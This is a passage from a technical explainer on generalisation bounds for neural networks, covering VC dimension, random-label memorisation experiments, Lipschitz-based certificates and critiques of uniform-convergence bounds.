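| Line in the plane | 3 | 1,200 |
| Linear rule with 11 inputs | 12 | 4,800 |
| Linear rule on images with 3,072 pixel values | 3,073 | 1.2 million |
| Network with an assumed VC dimension of a million | 1,000,000 | 400 million |
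| Network with three hidden layers of 512 | up to 116 million | up to 46 billion |

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, √(d/n) is about 4,800% for the last network in the table. Including the constants from the textbook's bound raises the number of examples required for a VC dimension of a million from 400 million to 83 billion.

These figures don't yet prove that the approach fails for this network, because 116 million is only an upper limit on its VC dimension. The networks that come close to the limit are specially constructed, and an ordinary network might fit far fewer labels. If this network's true VC dimension were 100, 50,000 images would be plenty.

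### Rademacher complexity and random labels

Rademacher complexity measures directly how well a class can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. Toss a coin for each input x_i to get a label σ_i of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over many rounds of coin tosses:

R = E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ]

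For a single function, R is 0, because the function agrees with half the coins on average. For a class that can fit every labelling, R is 1. The generalisation gap is at most R plus a small allowance for sampling, so the bound is vacuous when R = 1. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses the fact that R is at most 60√(d/n), where d is the VC dimension. R can be much smaller than that, because it depends on the actual inputs, not the worst possible ones.

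Finding the best function for each set of coin tosses is usually infeasible, but we can train a network on random labels and count how many it fits. The result can only underestimate R, since a better search might find a function that fits more of them.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, then trained them again after replacing every training label with a random one. Two were versions of Google's image architecture Inception, one with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, and one without. The others were a small version of AlexNet, an older image architecture, and two plain networks with hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. With the true labels, all five had a training error of zero.

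| Network | Weights | Test error after training on true labels | Training error on random labels | Test error after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 18.0% | 0% | 89.9% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

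Guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives a 90% error, so the networks in the last column had learned nothing about new images, though they had memorised almost all of the 50,000 random labels. The fourth network is the ten-class version of the one in the VC calculation. Its true VC dimension is therefore almost certainly not 100. A class that can fit nearly any labelling of the training set also has an R close to 1.

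Zhang and colleagues used the same training settings for random labels as for true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. In other experiments, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image differently, or replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data. They started fitting noise more easily than photographs with random labels, possibly because noise images differ more from one another. When only some of the labels were random, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, so the networks evidently used whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

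The largest experiment used ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger version of Inception fitted 95.2% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same architecture reached a test accuracy of 59.8%.

### Whether regularisation changes the result

Practitioners usually train networks with regularisers, which are meant to discourage memorisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation alters the images slightly each time the network processes them. If these methods keep training within a much smaller class of functions, the relevant VC dimension is smaller too.

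The evidence for this is weak. With weight decay at its usual strength, Inception and the plain network with three hidden layers still fitted all the random labels on CIFAR-10, and the network with one hidden layer fitted 99.2%. Inception also fitted over 99% with augmentation, after longer training on a different schedule. On ImageNet, it fitted 91.2% with both weight decay and dropout. AlexNet was the exception, because its training on random labels didn't converge with weight decay.

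With the true labels, combined regularisation (augmentation, dropout and weight decay) raised ImageNet test accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. But the network already generalised a great deal without it, since guessing would get only 0.1%.

### A network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorisation doesn't need many weights. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + k weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points with k inputs each. It computes

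c(x) = Σ_j w_j max(a·x − b_j, 0)

The vector a has k entries and maps each input to a single number. We choose a so that no two training examples get the same number, then sort the examples by this number and place a threshold b_j just below each one. The j-th ReLU is off for every earlier example, so we can choose the weights w_j one at a time without changing the outputs that are already correct.

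Suppose three examples have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 and the labels +1, −1 and +1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Only the first ReLU is on for the first example, so 0.5w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 2. For the second example, 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = −1, so w₂ = −8. For the third, 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 8 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 16.

For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 pixel values, this takes 103,072 weights. All five networks in the experiment have over ten times as many, but the evidence that they can memorise the dataset comes from the experiment itself. The weight count alone doesn't prove it, because the construction needs 50,000 hidden units and one of the five networks has only 512.

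### Which bounds this rules out

Suppose a bound on the gap holds for every data source and depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples. For Inception, the bound must be at least 90 points, because that was the gap when the network trained on random labels. Switching to the true labels changes none of the bound's inputs, so the bound is still at least 90 points, although the actual gap was 14.

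The argument applies to the VC dimension, which depends only on the architecture, and to Rademacher complexity, because only the labels differed between the two cases and the images were the same. Uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one training example can alter the trained model, also fails because it has to hold for every possible set of labels. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook that repeats the experiment, concludes that we may learn nothing about generalisation from a proof that training will reach a low training error, because training succeeds on random labels too.

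The argument doesn't cover bounds that use the labels or the trained weights. For example, a network that has memorised random labels might have larger weights than one that has learned a real pattern. The argument also doesn't cover bounds that hold only for some data sources.

### Why the theorem is still true

VC theory does apply to neural networks, and its bound has the right order of magnitude for the worst data source. One such source draws each example at random from d points that the class can shatter, then labels it with a nearly fair coin toss, slightly biased toward + or − depending on the point. A training set of n examples contains about n/d copies of each point, which is enough to detect a bias of about √(d/n) but not a much smaller one. When the biases are about √(d/n), any learning method will often choose the wrong label, and its error will exceed the best possible by an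 amount of the same order.

If d is a million and n is 50,000, about 95% of the points never appear in the training set, and the labels of the points that do appear give no information about the labels of the rest. Unlike these points, photographs of cats resemble one another. But the theorem makes no assumption about the data, so its bound has to be large enough to cover the unrelated points too.

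In recent work on this worst case, Mathiasen and colleagues found a learning method whose excess error is within a constant factor of the best possible for every class and data source. The constant in their theorem is 200 million. For the bank's linear rule, if the best possible weights err on 10% of applicants, guaranteeing an error within 5 percentage points of that would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ examples. The result settles how the error depends on d and n, but it wasn't meant for calculating a margin.

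### A large language model

The bound is uninformative even for large language models, which have far more training data per weight than image classifiers do. For a model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), WL log₂W is 70 billion × 80 × 36, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. This is 13 times the number of tokens, so √(d/n) is about 370%.

That formula is for plain ReLU networks. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved a similar bound for transformers of about WL log(TW), where T is the length of the input. With inputs of 8,192 tokens, it gives 2.7 × 10¹⁴. They also proved that some transformers nearly reach this bound. These transformers treat the input as a table of possible labellings and look up the right entry.

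Their proof requires hard attention, in which each position in the text reads only from the positions with the highest scores. Real models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over all positions. For softmax attention, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC dimension of a fixed architecture is finite and grows at most like the fourth power of the input length. The paper doesn't calculate the constant, which depends on the architecture, so the result gives no number for the model with 70 billion weights. Many models also use gated units, which multiply two values together. Yang and colleagues can cover one type of gated unit, but their formula then includes the square of the number of layers.

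All these results allow weights with unlimited precision. If each weight is stored in 16 bits, the model's 70 billion weights can be set in at most 2^(16 × 70 billion) ways, so its VC dimension is at most about 1.1 trillion. This is less than the number of training tokens and lowers √(d/n) to about 27%, so bounds based on the number of bits in a model are more promising.

But the theorem requires independent examples, and tokens aren't independent, because each one depends heavily on the text before it. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) proves VC bounds for some dependent data. The simplest way to restore independence is to use whole documents as the examples instead of tokens. If the documents average 1,000 tokens, there are only 15 billion of them, and even the 16-bit figure gives a gap of more than 800%.

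## Computing a Lipschitz bound and reading what it certifies

Unlike the VC dimension, the Lipschitz constant depends on the trained weights, so it can differ between a network that has learned a real pattern and one that has memorised random labels. Researchers have tried, mostly without success, to use the constant to bound error rates on new data. They have also used it to prove that small changes to an input can't alter a network's decision, but those proofs are nearly worthless unless the network was trained to have a small constant.

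### The product of the spectral norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function f, its largest stretching factor, is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. Here ‖v‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares.

A layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights W has a constant equal to the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1, since it never moves two numbers further apart. If one step stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, together they stretch them by at most 6. For a network with D layers, this gives

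L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_D‖

The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute but can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network has two inputs. The first layer multiplies them by 2 and 0.1, and after a ReLU, the second layer multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. Both layers have a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But each input is multiplied once by 2 and once by 0.1, so the true constant is 0.2. With five such pairs of layers in a row, the product is 1,024 and the true constant is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032.

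The product is wrong here because the layers stretch different directions. It would be exact only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most.

Units that are switched off also make the product too large. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the second layer subtracts one ReLU output from the other. Both layers have a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. The directions match perfectly this time, but a factor of 2 would require both ReLUs to be on together, and one of them is always off.

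Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, calculated how much these effects could matter in an idealised network where each layer stretches one random direction far more than the others. Each ReLU layer then passes on at most about 1/π of the stretch, so for five layers with four ReLU layers between them, the product is about 100 times too large. They also trained small networks with two inputs, for which a grid search can find the true constant quite accurately. Their method, SeqLip, finds which units would have to be on to stretch distances the most for each pair of neighbouring layers.

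| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |

For AlexNet, the product was 36 million, and an approximate version of SeqLip lowered the bound to 5.5 million. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) compares an upper bound with a lower bound based on the network's sensitivity at actual inputs. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the upper bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the lower bound, which is probably much closer to the true Lipschitz constant.

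### Tighter bounds and their limits

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Approximating it is also hard. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, under standard assumptions, no fast deterministic method can guarantee a tight estimate. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), guaranteeing an estimate within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer networks, because such an estimate would reveal whether the constant is zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

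These are worst-case results, and methods that take longer can still improve on the product. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) cites one that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, to analyse all the layers together. The method represents each ReLU only by the fact that its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much as its input, then searches for the smallest L it can prove.

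In the example with diagonal layers, this gives exactly 0.2. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the basic version still gives 2, because it doesn't account for the two units never being on together. Branching on the state of each ReLU, as some network verifiers do, would give the true value of 1, but this is feasible only for small networks. The semidefinite programs also become slow to solve as the number of units grows.

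Standard self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this for all the usual ways of measuring distance. Each output is a weighted average of the inputs, and the weights depend on products of inputs. If three positions have the values q, t and −t, and all the layer's own weights are 1, then at q = 0 the first output changes (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as q. That factor is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

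*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs are limited in size, although the known bounds grow with that limit and with the length of the text. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this condition is not very restrictive, because a model's finite vocabulary bounds its inputs. A finite bound is therefore possible in principle, but it may be too large to use.

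### Smoothness as the only assumption

Assuming only that the function to be learned has a small Lipschitz constant usually doesn't give a useful error bound in high dimensions. Each example limits the function's values at nearby inputs, but almost no inputs are near an example.

Cutting each pixel's brightness range in half divides the space of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. We can define a function on this space by tossing a coin for each cell. If the coin lands heads, the function rises with slope L from zero at the cell's edges to a peak in the middle, and if it lands tails, the function falls instead. The function has a Lipschitz constant of L however the coins land. An example in one cell gives no information about the sign in any other, so a training set of 60,000 digits leaves the sign undetermined in almost every cell.

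Halving the scale at which we want to know the function doubles the number of cells once for each input, which is a factor of 4 for two inputs and 2,048 for the bank's 11. Images of real digits occupy a tiny part of the space of all images, and if ten numbers were enough to describe them, the factor would be only 1,024. But a Lipschitz constant doesn't include that information, so a useful bound needs further assumptions or has to use the trained network.

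### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The best-known bound of the latter kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It uses the margin, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the highest other score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

true error ≤ (share of training examples with a margin of at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R ln h / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

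R = ( ∏ ρ_i‖W_i‖ ) × ( Σ (‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

The terms are as follows:

- γ is any positive margin threshold. A higher one makes the second term smaller but counts more training examples as errors.
- n is the number of training examples, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all their input values. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖/n equals B/√n.
- h is the largest number of units in any layer, including the inputs.
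- ρ_i is the Lipschitz constant of the i-th activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The first factor of R is therefore the usual upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.
- M_i is a reference matrix chosen before training, such as zero, or the identity for networks whose layers start close to it.
- ‖·‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of a table's rows, with one row for each unit in the layer.
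- Õ hides constant factors and some logarithms.

Dividing by γ makes the comparison fair. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but makes both R and every margin 10 times as large, so the division cancels the rescaling. Nagarajan points out that a bound without the spectral norms would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make it arbitrarily small.

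The proof replaces each layer with one from a finite list of similar layers, so that a union bound can cover all the resulting networks. An error in one layer can grow by a factor of at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms before it reaches the output. If the final error is small compared with γ, examples with margins larger than γ stay correctly classified. The more the layers can amplify an error, the finer the list has to be, and the larger the bound becomes.

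Suppose the example network with five pairs of layers has 50,000 training inputs of length 1, and let every M_i be zero. The product of spectral norms is 1,024 and the other factor of R is about 33, so R is about 34,000. The network shrinks distances so much that no margin can exceed 0.00032. Even if γ is 0.00032, the main term is about 330,000, or 33 million per cent, ignoring the hidden factors. The classical √(p/m) gives 3%, because the network has only 40 weights.

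No proof that uses only the spectral norms could fix this. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of the set of networks whose spectral norms have a given product grows in proportion to that product. The set includes networks whose layers all stretch the same direction most, and a bound for the whole set has to allow for them. For example, ten copies of diag(2, 0.1) can stretch distances by a factor of 1,024.

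### How large the bound is in practice

The bound does distinguish learning from memorisation. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but dividing them by R and the size of the data showed clearly smaller margins for random labels. These normalised margins were about as small on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training even after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth.

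They used the bound to compare networks and datasets, which seems the right use, because its values are enormous. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) calculates the corresponding capacity measure for VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, as about 10¹⁵. This measure takes the place of the VC dimension d in √(d/n), so with 50,000 training images the bound is about 14 million per cent. The capacity measure is also far above the network's VC dimension, though that comparison ignores factors such as depth.

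*On Tighter Generalization Bound for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports smaller values for a simplified VGG-19 whose filters all had a norm of 1. Earlier spectral-norm bounds were between 10⁸ and 10⁹, and the paper's own bound was between 10⁴ and 10⁵, so all of them are vacuous. Constraints like this one matter when comparing published figures. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) also limits every spectral norm to 1 before evaluating its bounds and describes this as standard practice, but a network trained normally would have much larger norms.

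*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) also found that the best Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous for networks trained in the usual way. UBC's lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023) give the example of a proof that the error rate is less than 17, or 1,700%. The bounds can even grow with the training set. Training a network to withstand deliberately altered inputs tends to raise its spectral complexity, according to *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023), so a network can become more stable on real inputs while its bound gets worse.

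### A certificate for one input

The same constant is much more useful for a question about a single decision. Suppose the chosen class leads the runner-up by m. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2 × r, because one can rise while the other falls. The scores move by at most L times the change in the input. The decision therefore can't change if the change in the input is smaller than

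m / (√2 × L)

With m = 5, this radius is 0.0035 for L = 1,024 and 3.5 for L = 1. The calculation needs no assumption about the data, and once L is known, it takes a single run of the network. By comparison, the proofs of sufficient feature sets for large image networks took more than an hour per image.

A large margin alone guarantees very little. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 100. A network with a constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same photograph, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

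Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L reduces the constant to 1, but it also divides the margins by L, so the certified radius doesn't change. Training has to increase the margins relative to the constant to produce useful certificates.

### Networks trained to have small constants

The most common approach makes every layer's Lipschitz constant 1 and keeps the product of these constants close to the network's true constant. Researchers use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve all lengths, so that layers don't stretch some directions more than others. They also replace ReLU with other functions to avoid losing distance when units switch off. For example, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the absolute value of some of a layer's values and leaves the rest unchanged.

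Training normally moves the weights away from orthogonality. An early method penalised the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, but this only keeps the weights nearly orthogonal. Other methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal. Hu and colleagues adjust each training step so that the weights stay orthogonal, which made it practical to train networks with up to two billion weights.

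The training objective also has to reward large margins. One way is to subtract √2 × L × ε from the correct class's score during training, where ε is the desired radius. The correct class's original score then has to exceed every other score by at least that amount to avoid a penalty.

The table shows the share of test images that Hu and colleagues' networks, trained without extra data, both classified correctly and certified at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Brightness is measured from 0 to 1.

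| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. Hu and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network for a radius of 1. Its accuracy was 41.0%, and it certified 22.4% of the images.

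The main drawback of certified networks is lower accuracy. In the comparison by Turan and colleagues, the ordinary ImageNet network reached 76.0%, 19 points more than the best certified one. Certified accuracy rises only slowly with network size. A network with two billion weights, trained without extra images, certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at the smallest radius. An earlier network with 86 million weights certified 37.6%, or 40.7% when computer-generated images were added to its training set. Generated images also helped Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where a network with 512 million weights reached an accuracy of 92.7% and certified 81.7% of images at the smallest radius. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so closing the gap with data alone would take a lot more data.

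### When the certificate itself is wrong

Software usually computes a spectral norm with the power method, which multiplies a random vector by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result, and repeats this until the stretching factor settles. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 5% too low for each of ten layers, the radius is 67% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above.

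Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in a widely used program for issuing certificates. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. Rounding errors cause further problems because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. An auditor should therefore check both the formula and how the software computes the constant.

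### Certificates for other networks

A user who can't retrain a network can instead use randomised smoothing. This adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p and q are the probabilities of the two most common answers, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q))

Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this radius is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over noise limits how quickly the transformed probabilities can change. But p and q have to be estimated from many runs of the network, so the certificate holds only at a stated confidence level. It also applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer.

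Transformers are still hard to certify with deterministic bounds. Newhouse and colleagues trained them with limits on every weight matrix and changed the parts that inflate the Lipschitz constant. A standard transformer layer adds its output to its input. Even if the layer's own constant is 1, the sum can double distances, so 12 layers could stretch them by a factor of 4,096. They replaced the sum with a weighted average. They also removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by a larger number, which gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs stay small.

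Their largest model had 145 million weights and learned to predict the next token of internet text. With a proved Lipschitz bound of 10, it predicted the correct token 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A looser limit on the weights raised accuracy to 36.5% and the bound to 10¹¹⁰. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and gave a bound of 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, any certified radius would be far below a computer's rounding error.

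The true constant is probably much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in that last model exceeded 160, while the baseline's largest was 148,480. Small models did better. One trained on Shakespeare's works had a bound below 2 and was right 60% of the time. Still, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of image networks.

Text also needs a different measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by a numerical amount such as 0.14. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that certifies how many edits can be made to a text without changing a classifier's decision.

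### A stable decision can be wrong

A Lipschitz certificate can hold for a wrong prediction. A model that approves every loan has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so no change to an application can alter its decision, but it is wrong about everyone who defaults. Similarly, a certificate for a misclassified photograph proves only that the network gives the same wrong label to every photograph within the certified distance.

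To turn certificates into an error bound, we need fresh labelled examples. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points around the certified accuracy of 73.2%. If nobody used those images to choose the network, we can say with 95% confidence that the network correctly classifies at least 71.8% of new photographs from the same source, even if someone alters each by up to 0.14. The Lipschitz constant extends the guarantee to altered images, which an ordinary held-out test can't do, but the rate itself comes from the test set.

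A radius also doesn't explain a decision, because it is the same in every direction and so doesn't show which inputs mattered. It can occasionally rule out an effect from a particular change. Suppose the bank's model codes sex as 0 or 1 and measures income in thousands of dollars. A certified radius of 1.5 proves that changing an applicant's sex alone, or their income alone by less than $1,500, would leave the decision unchanged. A radius of 0.8 wouldn't show whether sex mattered.

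## Checking whether a better capacity measure could rescue the bound

Researchers have proposed dozens of capacity measures to replace the VC dimension in bounds on the generalisation gap, most of them calculated from the trained weights. Nearly all the resulting bounds are vacuous for real networks, as the spectral bound is. Most of the measures also fail an easier test, which is whether the bound rises and falls with the true error. Defenders of the bounds argue that one that passes this test can be informative even if loose constants in its proof make it vacuous. Part of the problem may be that nearly all the proofs rely on uniform convergence, the property that training error and true error are close for every function in a class at once.

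### Train on more data

A simple way to test a proposed bound is to train the same architecture on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 examples, stop each run at the same margin, and calculate both the test error and the bound. The test error normally falls as the training set grows. If the bound rises, it isn't tracking whatever makes the network generalise.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, ran this test on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their networks had five layers of 1,024 units each. Training continued until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The table shows how each quantity changed with the number of training examples, n.

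| Quantity | Growth | With ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls by 63% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least n^0.4 | grows at least 2.5 times |
| Product of spectral norms | about n | grows about 10 times |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | grow at least 4.8 times |

The last row covers the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues. Both formulas divide by √n, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than √n. The older bound √(p/n), where p is the number of weights, passes this test because p stays the same as n grows. Replacing p with norms was meant to tighten the bound, but unlike p, the norms grow with the training set.

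Raising the margin threshold didn't remove the growth. Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights wouldn't help either, because two networks trained from the same start on separate samples also ended further apart as n grew. These networks were trained with a batch size of one, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The experiment therefore shows that the bounds can worsen as n grows, but not that they always do.

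### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that some learning problems defeat every bound of this type, however cleverly someone chooses the measure. Their simplest example is a linear classifier:

1. Each input has a short signal and a long noise part of D numbers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise numbers are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of the noise is about 32.
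2. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step. The signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of all the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label.
3. On a new example, the signal contributes 4y to the output. The new noise is unrelated to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, that is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about one new example in 25,000.
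4. On a training example, the stored noise includes the example's own noise, which adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, so the training error is zero.
5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the signals and labels. Each example's own noise contributes −32y, the output is about −28y, and the classifier is wrong on every one.

The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed training set is as probable as the original. A uniform-convergence bound at 95% confidence can exclude up to 5% of possible training sets, but on the rest it has to hold for every classifier. At most another 5% of training sets have a reversed version that is excluded, so for at least 90% the bound has to hold on both versions. It therefore has to cover the classifier trained on the original set and measured on the reversed one, where its error is 100%. The classifier's true error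 is 0.004%, so the bound on the difference is at least 99.996%.

Shrinking the class to the functions that training selects doesn't give a useful bound, though many researchers hoped it would after the random-label experiments. The class in this proof contains only those functions, and every classifier in it is almost perfect on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter show that even a bound with a different value for each classifier is nearly vacuous for most training sets.

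This is consistent with the textbook theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem is about whether a class is learnable in general. A particular algorithm can still do well on a particular data source without uniform convergence.

### Two spheres

The linear example has noise built into it, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a ReLU network trained in the usual way. Each input had 1,000 numbers. One class was spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1. The network had 100,000 hidden units, and they stopped training when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

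Moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and swapping its label produces the bad dataset. It has the same distribution as the original training set because both classes are spread evenly. The network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. Pictures of the decision boundary show that it bulges outwards near a training point, far enough to put both spheres on the same side, so the moved point gets its old label. The boundary usually runs between the spheres near a random new point.

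They conjecture that large networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many small irregularities around the training data. The irregularities rarely affect new examples, but they prevent uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. The evidence for this in real image classifiers is indirect. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence would work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

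### Ranking thousands of networks

A measure that fails in constructed examples could still be a useful guide in practice. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 image classifiers. Their main analysis used 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained all the networks to about the same loss, because otherwise the training loss alone could predict the generalisation gap.

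They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly by generalisation gap, minus the share it orders incorrectly. A measure that tracked depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the scores over the seven settings. The same measure would score only 0.11 on this average.

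| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Sharpness relative to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random errors of 2 points added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

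The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from an input to an output. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can noticeably raise the training error. The sharpness bound uses the worst change to the weights, while the PAC-Bayes bound uses random changes.

The best measure ranked about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound ranked only 23% correctly, so reversing its ranking would have been more accurate than using any other measure in the table. Much of this result comes from depth. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this experiment but larger VC dimensions and products of spectral norms. Dropout had a similar effect, because more dropout usually reduced the gap while the norms increased.

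A measure can predict well on average and still fail completely in some cases. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) compared the worst-case performance of 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. For every measure, they found at least one change of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalization, whatever the random seed.

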